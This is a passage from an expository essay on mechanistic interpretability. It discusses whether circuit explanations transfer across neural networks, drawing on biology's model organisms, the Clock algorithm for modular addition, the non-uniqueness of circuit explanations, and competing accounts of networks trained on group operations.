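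Physicists use "universality" for systems that behave alike although their parts differ, which is nearly the reverse of Olah and colleagues' prediction in "Zoom In" that the parts themselves would recur. A theory of the physicists' kind could succeed even if no two networks had matching circuits.

### Why a fly can stand in for a human

Biologists have often extrapolated from the wrong organism. Gregor Mendel found his rules in peas but failed to extend them to hawkweed, which biologists later discovered can reproduce asexually. Hugo de Vries built a programme of experimental evolution on the evening primrose, whose chromosomes behave very unusually. T. H. Morgan was luckier with the fruit fly, whose genetic mechanisms turned out to be very general. Researchers later found DNA sequences in mice and humans almost identical to those that control the development of the front and back of a fly's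 body.

Common descent gives biologists a reason to expect such matches. Darden reports an argument by Marcel Weber, a philosopher of biology, that two distantly related species with the same complicated mechanism are unlikely to have evolved it separately. Their common ancestor probably had it, so the ancestor's other descendants probably do too. Finding a mechanism in two distantly related species can therefore support a conclusion about thousands that nobody has examined. Evolution also reuses pieces of mechanisms in new combinations, so a part found in flies may exist in humans even if the whole mechanism does not.

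Common descent makes animal and human mechanisms likely to be similar, but doesn't guarantee it in any particular case. A biologist could check by studying the human mechanism directly, but then the animal study would be unnecessary. To address this problem, Daniel Steel proposes in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that biologists compare the animal and human mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. An earlier difference that matters will usually affect a later stage too, so checking a late stage can make it unnecessary to check the ones before it.

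Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. In both animals the liver converts the poison into a compound that damages DNA, but mice neutralize this compound much more effectively. Human livers resemble rat livers at this stage, and the resulting DNA damage in humans is also closer to that in rats. Researchers can therefore conclude that the rat is the better guide to human risk, even without knowing every step by which damaged DNA leads to a tumour.

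### What networks have instead of ancestors

Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor in this sense. Their weights start from different random numbers, and nothing one network learns passes to the other. If both contain the same circuit, it must have formed twice. Weber's argument works only if the same mechanism is unlikely to form twice, so it cannot support a conclusion about a third network.

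The closer biological comparison is convergent evolution, as in the separately evolved eyes of octopuses and humans. Similar solutions arise because the problem is similar and few solutions work well. Networks often share an architecture, much of their training data and the procedure that updates their weights (the optimizer). A circuit that forms repeatedly under these conditions is evidence about the conditions, unlike a mechanism that two species inherited, which may only be evidence about their ancestor.

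Researchers can also sample networks in a way that biologists cannot sample species. Suppose they train 50 networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and all 50 contain a certain circuit. If 6% of all such networks lacked the circuit, the probability of finding it in all 50 would be 0.94⁵⁰, which is less than 5%. So the circuit is probably present in at least 94% of networks trained this way. This estimate doesn't apply to a new architecture or dataset, and nobody can afford to train the largest models 50 times.

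Models fine-tuned from the same original share an ancestor, unlike separately trained networks. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples, so the models inherit all of the original's weights and then diverge. A researcher who knows a circuit in the original has good reason to look for it in the same place in its descendants. Steel's procedure is also easy to apply, because the descendants' parts correspond one to one and the researcher can compare their activations at a late stage. For separately trained networks, the researcher must first work out which parts correspond, since the twelfth neuron in one has no special relation to the twelfth in another.

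Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should investigate complex AI systems as they would organisms. Their example is the InceptionV1 curve detectors, and they consider the hand-built replacement circuit a severe test of the explanation. They also discuss the objection that companies may develop large models faster than anyone can explain them, and answer that insights into one language model "may well transfer" to others. In support, they note that developers converge on similar architectures, and cite an argument by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should come to function in similar ways.

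These reasons to expect convergence are weaker than the evidence biologists have from family trees. A hard task may rule out most solutions and still leave several. When Kästner and Crook call for "generalisable insights", they mostly mean insights that carry over to new inputs to the same system. Their example is CLIP, an image model that mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both a thing's picture and its written name, which makes the error predictable for other objects and labels. That finding does not show whether another image model would make the same error.

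Any comparison between networks also depends on how researchers divide them into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. A biologist may study a cell, an organ or a whole animal, and the right choice depends on the purpose. They therefore think feature splitting in larger sparse autoencoders may be less of a problem than it seems. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

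This is reasonable for a single network, but it makes networks harder to compare. If two teams divide two networks differently, their circuits may differ only because of that choice. Franklin-Hall (2016) makes a related criticism of the mechanists in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. She argues that they require an explanation to describe the proper parts at the right level, but do not adequately specify which parts and levels those are. Biologists can often manage without a general answer because they agree in practice on units such as genes and proteins, but circuit researchers do not yet have an agreed unit.

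Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think the field should look for general principles. *Evaluating Explanations* assesses several interpretability methods against qualities that philosophers value in explanations. Circuit analysis does well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification and appeal to general principles. They compare listing all of a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. Their companion paper defines mechanistic interpretability by its search for step-by-step causes, in contrast to explanation by general laws. They consider the two compatible because a law can help explain and connect low-level mechanisms.

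One of their measures makes the demand for unification precise. For two observations x₁ and x₂ and an explanation E, it is

log₂ [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

which compares how well E predicts the observations together with how well it predicts them separately. Suppose that a task has two possible circuits, and that E implies that two networks trained on it will form the same one, but not which. Each observed circuit then has probability ½, and so does the observed pair. The ratio is ½ divided by ¼, or 2, and E scores one bit. An explanation on which each network settles on a circuit independently, with equal chances, scores zero.

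## The modular addition circuit, step by step

Generalizing from one mechanism requires a well-explained first case, and the best candidate among neural networks is a circuit that adds numbers modulo a prime. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a later paper on multiplication, calls the addition algorithm "fully reverse-engineered".

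### The task and the delay in learning it

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Clock times work this way with p = 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

The network receives each number from 0 to p − 1 as a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90. It is trained on part of the p × p addition table and tested on the rest. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares such tasks to solving a Sudoku puzzle. A network can memorize the entries it was trained on, but that does not help it fill in the others.

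Power and colleagues found that a network may memorize first and generalize only much later, which they called grokking. In their most dramatic example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. On the remaining questions, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took almost 1,000,000 to get nearly all of them right. On another task, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes to training.

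Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and trained a transformer on 30% of them. It had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. It received two numbers and an equals sign, and gave its answer at the equals sign. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with strong weight decay. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

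### Adding by rotation

The network's algorithm places the numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the point

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

With k = 1, the numbers 0 to p − 1 lie around the circle in order. With k = 2, each number is two places past the previous one, so the full sequence goes around twice. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leaves a point where it was, just as adding p leaves a remainder unchanged. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

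The first step is a lookup, because the network's weights store the points for each token. The second step finds the point for a + b. Writing w for 2πk/p, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Both identities multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A single neuron cannot multiply two inputs exactly, but Zhong and colleagues point out that attention can do the multiplication, because the weights that scale each token's information depend on the tokens. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each head's weight on the first number was approximately one half plus a wave that depended on a minus the same wave for b. Two of the heads multiplied this weight by information at the same frequency as the wave, which gave some of the products in the identities. The other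 two mainly strengthened the signal from the first step, and the neurons completed the calculation.

In the third step, the network scores every candidate answer c:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. This step needs one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the last weights can store them and the network doesn't need to multiply activations again. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

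A small case shows the arithmetic. Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22
sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2. The table shows how each candidate scores.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
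|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 come fairly close, scoring 0.62 to the right answer's 1. Different wrong answers score high at frequencies 2 and 3, so adding those frequencies widens the gap, and the right answer then scores 3 while each wrong answer scores −0.5.

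With p = 113, a single frequency is much less reliable, because the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998 and the correct answer gets 1. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and the trained network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99, which almost cancels its score at frequency 14. When all five frequencies are weighted equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

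Five frequencies are enough because the number required grows slowly with p. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves that, if the frequencies are random, this number grows no faster than the logarithm of p. By the paper's formula, four random frequencies are enough for p = 113 to give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores below 90% of the correct answer's score. For a modulus of a million, twelve are enough.

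### The evidence for the circuit

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each one. They applied it to the weights that store the points for each token and found that only six of the 56 frequencies had noticeable strength. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six. The attention weights and the neurons' activations also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. They considered these patterns only suggestive, because a network could contain waves and use them in some other way.

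They then checked the formulas. If the algorithm is right, the weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores should contain ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Those ten patterns reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. Projecting the activations onto each pattern should give either cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and these functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the projections. The network produces more than 1.4 million final scores, one for each candidate and each pair of inputs. The predicted formula, which has only five adjustable coefficients, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in those scores.

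Most individual neurons also fit the explanation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation.

The strongest evidence comes from altering the network. The table gives the loss on pairs not in the training set. Loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct answer. It is 0 for a perfect network and about 4.7 for one that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

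| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the scores with the predicted formula | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing everything else improved its performance. The parts outside the explanation were therefore mostly noise for this task. Ablating any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, so the network depended on all of them.

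These tests mostly examined one step at a time, but small errors could build up when the steps run in sequence. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) therefore ran the explanation's steps in order and compared each result with the network's own at that stage. They also inserted these results into the network to see whether its answers changed. They found no mismatches on their test inputs, which puts the error rate below 0.034% with 95% confidence.

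That result depends on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues treated two versions of the middle step's output as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they rounded the values to one decimal place and compared them directly, they differed on practically every input. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the explanation is behaviourally faithful, but its intermediate values match the network's only approximately.

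The middle step also has a gap. Nanda and colleagues established what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative sums to zero produce that output. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that a description provides no understanding of how the neurons work if the only way to check it is to run every possible input. They filled the gap for a related network, with p = 59 and constant attention, that uses a variant called the Pizza algorithm. That network's neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.

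Yip and colleagues could then prove an upper limit on the error of this approximation without trying every input. For the four frequencies in their main network, the proven limits were 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The gap shows that they understood the neurons only partly. Their account also does not cover Nanda and colleagues' network, where attention varies with the input.

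### Watching the circuit form

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies they had found to study earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. It stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

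Over the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together, as expected if the network was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, ordinary training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually replacing memorized answers with calculated ones. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, when the total size of the weights also fell sharply. By then the circuit was largely in place, and weight decay was removing the remaining memorized answers.

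Further experiments support this account of the delay. Without weight decay or some other method that discourages complicated solutions, the networks never grokked. When the training set included at least 60% of the pairs, they generalized immediately, probably because memorizing so many pairs requires larger weights than the circuit does.

The researchers had to finish training and analyse the network before they knew which frequencies the progress measures should track. They also could not predict when the jump would happen. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) addresses the second problem with a mathematical account of how long the transition takes.

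The three phases may also differ between networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network without attention, with p = 23. They describe memorization followed by two stages of generalization. Test loss in their network dropped sharply while the weights were still growing, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' network shrank the whole time its circuit was forming.

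### How the result does on the four tests

This explanation of a single network is among the best in circuit research, but it does less well on the four tests for a general result: transfer, prediction, derivation and a statement of where it fails.

The researchers found the algorithm by examining the network's internals, rather than predicting it in advance. They used the explanation to make risky predictions about what would happen when they altered the network, and these were correct. But the explanation provides no way to work out another network's frequencies from that network's architecture and training data.

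The explanation also lacks a derivation. The training experiments show that weight decay and limited data affect when the circuit appears, but not why gradient descent should arrive at waves at all. Researchers including He and colleagues have since tried to derive this for simpler networks.

The explanation's scope within this network is unusually clear because researchers can check all 12,769 possible inputs, which is impossible for a language model. However, the explanation does not specify which architectures or training methods should produce the same circuit.

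The explanation also doesn't imply that any other network works the same way, so Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starts and repeated the main checks. All four used the Clock algorithm, but with different sets of frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Ablating frequency 14, which the first network needed, probably wouldn't have harmed either of these two.

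## Whether one network has only one correct circuit explanation

Two research teams can explain the same network in incompatible ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a network trained on group operations, a class of tasks that includes modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) each gave an explanation of it that seemed valid, but the mechanisms they described contradicted each other. Researchers can't generalize from such a network until they settle which mechanism, if either, it uses.

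Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of observation could, in principle, determine its value. If two boxes can only be weighed together, the weight of each is not identifiable, however often the weighing is repeated. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests.

### Every explanation of a very small network

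In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they tried every subnetwork on its own and kept those that still gave the right answers. For each of these circuits, they looked for every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a logical formula for XOR and guessed which neurons carried out each step. They then swapped activations between inputs and kept a guess only if every swap changed the output as the formula predicted.

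The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas in this network. Both passed, with 159 ways in total to assign their steps to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that preferring the simplest circuit does not solve the problem.

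But the totals exaggerate the disagreement. In one network the paper describes in detail, a neuron counts as a "not both" gate if the boundary between false and true is −0.003, and as a "neither" gate if the boundary is 0.321. Its activation must therefore fall into three ranges, for no inputs on, one on and both on. The two readings conflict only because the search required every neuron to be either true or false. Two of the formulas that passed in this network use the same neurons for the same steps and differ only in which state counts as true. Other explanations assign a step to different neurons, which is a more serious conflict.

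*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in larger models, namely language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few connections in common can produce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some must produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small difference in output does not change it.

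The amount of ambiguity varies from case to case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Further tests can also distinguish between some competing circuits, as in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), where the circuits compared were not functionally interchangeable.

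### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

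The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using any layer of BERT, an early language model. But they didn't do significantly better on any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network can still pass on information about which words it received, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned to work out the sentiment during training. Another experiment, in which probes read the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160M, passed the same test because the probes did clearly better on the model's final layers than on randomized versions.

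*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would also report their uncertainty and compare the result with explicit alternatives, such as a random network. If a method does at least as well on n of B random networks as on the trained one, then

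p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

An explanation can pass this test without being unique, because a trained network may contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. In the paper's example, A and B both copy an input X, and the output is on if either A or B is on. Switching off only one of them doesn't change the output, so "A is the circuit" and "B is the circuit" both pass a test that keeps only the proposed circuit. The two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity cannot decide between them.

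A researcher can rule out the B-only explanation by turning A on while X is off. The output comes on, which that explanation fails to predict. Turning B on instead rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both pathways. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that predict every result correctly. In large networks, though, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

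This objection is weaker against the modular addition circuit. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in their explanation, the network stopped answering correctly, and a complete second pathway would probably have prevented that.

### Features that change with the random seed

Many circuit studies of language models use features from a sparse autoencoder as their units, but training another autoencoder on the same model can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller autoencoders trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average autoencoder's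 features appeared in no other run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up activations, but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement when they trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction within about 45 degrees of it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, with about 52% of features reappearing in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Paulo and Belrose studied different models, mostly used larger dictionaries and applied a stricter matching rule.

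The unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable features. Many of the unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

Together, the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in each run, meaning that their directions could be combined to produce nearly the same set of vectors. Many different sets of directions can span the same subspace, so each run may have found a different set. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can cause such instability, though not that it causes all the instability in real models.

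Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. Stability is therefore a better test of a feature than whether someone can describe it.

### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues start from the principle that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives a striking example: setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Hu and colleagues then set out five principles:

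1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a network merely contains from information it uses.
3. Distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another, as well as what each one does.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and implementations, and reconsider the original choice of unit in the light of it.

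The third principle limits what ablation can show. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that depend on the silenced one, so it does not isolate what that region does. Ablation in language models can have the opposite problem, because later parts of a model may partly compensate for a missing attention head. In both cases, the measured effect combines the part's own contribution with the rest of the system's response.

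To establish a part's role, researchers have to specify what operation it performs and derive predictions from it. For example, if an attention head copies a number, replacing that number should change the copied value downstream and leave unrelated quantities unchanged. Testing such predictions can rule out explanations that correctly identify the head as important but misdescribe what it does.

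The fifth principle suggests a way to use results that are not unique. If several explanations assign a step to different neurons but give the same order of steps, the order is better supported than the choice of neurons and is a better candidate for comparison with other networks.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

The strictest standard so far requires an explanation to help prove how well a network performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer's single attention head gave every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one lower, and copied what it attended to.

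Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is. An explanation can make the proof much shorter by showing that many of those checks are unnecessary. The proof has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect, so an inaccurate explanation gives a weak guarantee. The table shows the averages for three kinds of proof.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
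|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the details of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The division into paths allowed the result to be checked only on sequences with at most three different numbers and then extended to the rest. The shortest proofs also relied on simplifications, such as treating attention as depending only on a number's size. These proofs gave better guarantees for networks that fitted this simplification more closely.

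Proofs of this kind can be used to compare rival explanations by how strong a guarantee each gives for a given length. They do not show that only one explanation is correct, since two could do equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless consider the approach promising because it takes several qualities of a good explanation into account at once. Wu and colleagues later applied it to group operations, the subject of the disputed explanations by Chughtai's and Stander's teams. They found that a more detailed explanation gave a stronger guarantee at the same length.

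The method is hard to use on large models mainly because small errors accumulate. In a real network these errors may largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show that it doesn't occur. Researchers also had to write a separate proof strategy by hand for each kind of model and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to avoid the handwork by building the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one dictionary. The method gave informative limits on the error within single layers of a small story-writing model, but no useful guarantee for the whole model.

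Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, address the narrower question of how far an autoencoder's copy of a model's activations can differ from the originals when words are replaced with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, a new training method reduced the proven limit on this difference by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The autoencoder may not be the only cause, because GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

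### Can several explanations be true?

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation needs to be useful, not unique. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, pointing out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network's behaviour.

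The reply is most convincing when the explanations describe different levels. "The network adds numbers by rotation" and "its neurons approximate the area under a curve" can both be true, because the second explains how the network carries out part of the first. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level. Two complete accounts that place the same step in different neurons cannot both be right, although a third might include both sets of neurons as redundant pathways.

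*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between these views. It argues that researchers may choose what they want to explain, but that how well each explanation answers their question is then objective. If several explanations do equally well, it recommends reporting all of them or describing what they have in common.

Whether a network has only one correct circuit explanation matters especially when comparing networks. Suppose two networks have the same pair of redundant pathways, but a team studying one network reports the first pathway and a team studying the other reports the second. Each report may help predict the behavior of the network it describes, but together they would wrongly suggest that the networks work differently.

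## Whether different networks learn the same algorithm for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues trained five networks to add modulo 113, and all five learned the Clock algorithm, differing only in the frequencies they used. But the five networks had the same architecture and task. Between 2023 and 2025, several teams varied the architecture or the task, and they disagreed about whether the algorithm stayed the same.

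### One algorithm for every finite group

The integers modulo p form a group under addition. A group is a set in which any two members combine to give a member of the set, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, S₅, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

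Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses what mathematicians call a representation, a rule that gives each member g a matrix ρ(g), so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is always the matrix for a combined with b. On their account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c:

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

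Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the correct answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest trace possible. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk/p as before. The Clock algorithm is therefore a special case, with one representation for each frequency.

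Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups with two architectures. In one network trained on S₅, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When they removed the part of the neurons' activations that matched the more important of the two product matrices, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues used these results to separate two claims. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that networks share underlying principles but implement them with partly arbitrary features and circuits. Every network seemed to use the proposed algorithm, which supported the weak claim. But 50 networks trained on S₅ from different random starts learned different representations, and different numbers of them, which counted against the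 strong claim. The researchers had also wrongly expected networks to learn only the simplest representations sufficient for the task. They still thought that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of features, from which each network learns some.

### Cosets in networks that combine shuffles

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network to multiply permutations of five and six objects (the groups S₅ and S₆) and found a different algorithm.

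A simplified version of their example shows how it works. Suppose a neuron helps to decide whether two shuffles in a row move the first card to fifth place. The first shuffle moves that card to some place, say place i. The second shuffle moves whatever is in some place, say place j, to fifth place. The answer is yes exactly when i equals j. The network can check this by giving each place a number for the first shuffle and the opposite number for the second:

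| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if i is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The neuron adds the two numbers. If i and j are both 2, the sum is 0 and the neuron stays inactive. If i is 2 and j is 4, the sum is 4, and the neuron's activity rules out fifth place. If i is 4 and j is 2, the sum is −4, which the neuron turns into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this case. There are 25 such questions, one for each card and final place, and their answers together identify the shuffle.

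The shuffles that leave the first card in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the group of all shuffles. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same fixed member of the whole group gives a coset. For example, all the shuffles that move the first card to fifth place form a coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅, the group of five-card shuffles, and 100 on the six-card group. The vast majority of neurons had almost constant inputs within the cosets of some subgroup.

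In their most telling test, they replaced the rule that turns negative sums into zero with one that makes them positive. If the coset explanation is right, this should lower the loss, because each neuron would then respond to every mismatch. The average loss fell from about 0.000002 to less than a billionth, a drop that Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm gives no reason to expect.

Stander and colleagues could also explain most of the earlier evidence. Scores that count how many cosets the true answer shares with a candidate are correlated with the traces in Chughtai and colleagues' formula, even if the network never multiplies matrices. When Stander and colleagues looked for the matrices in the weights, they found only the simplest ones, which are single numbers that indicate whether a shuffle is even or odd. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu,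 Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later proposed another circuit for these tasks.

The coset result undermined Chughtai and colleagues' case for weak universality, because their networks probably did not use the principle they all seemed to share.

### Averaging instead of rotating

Networks can learn more than one algorithm for modular addition. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. In one, they fixed the attention so that every token always received the same weight. This network could not use attention to multiply, as the Clock algorithm requires, but it could still average the two points on the circle, which gives half their sum. Zhong and colleagues called its solution the Pizza algorithm.

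The midpoint of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

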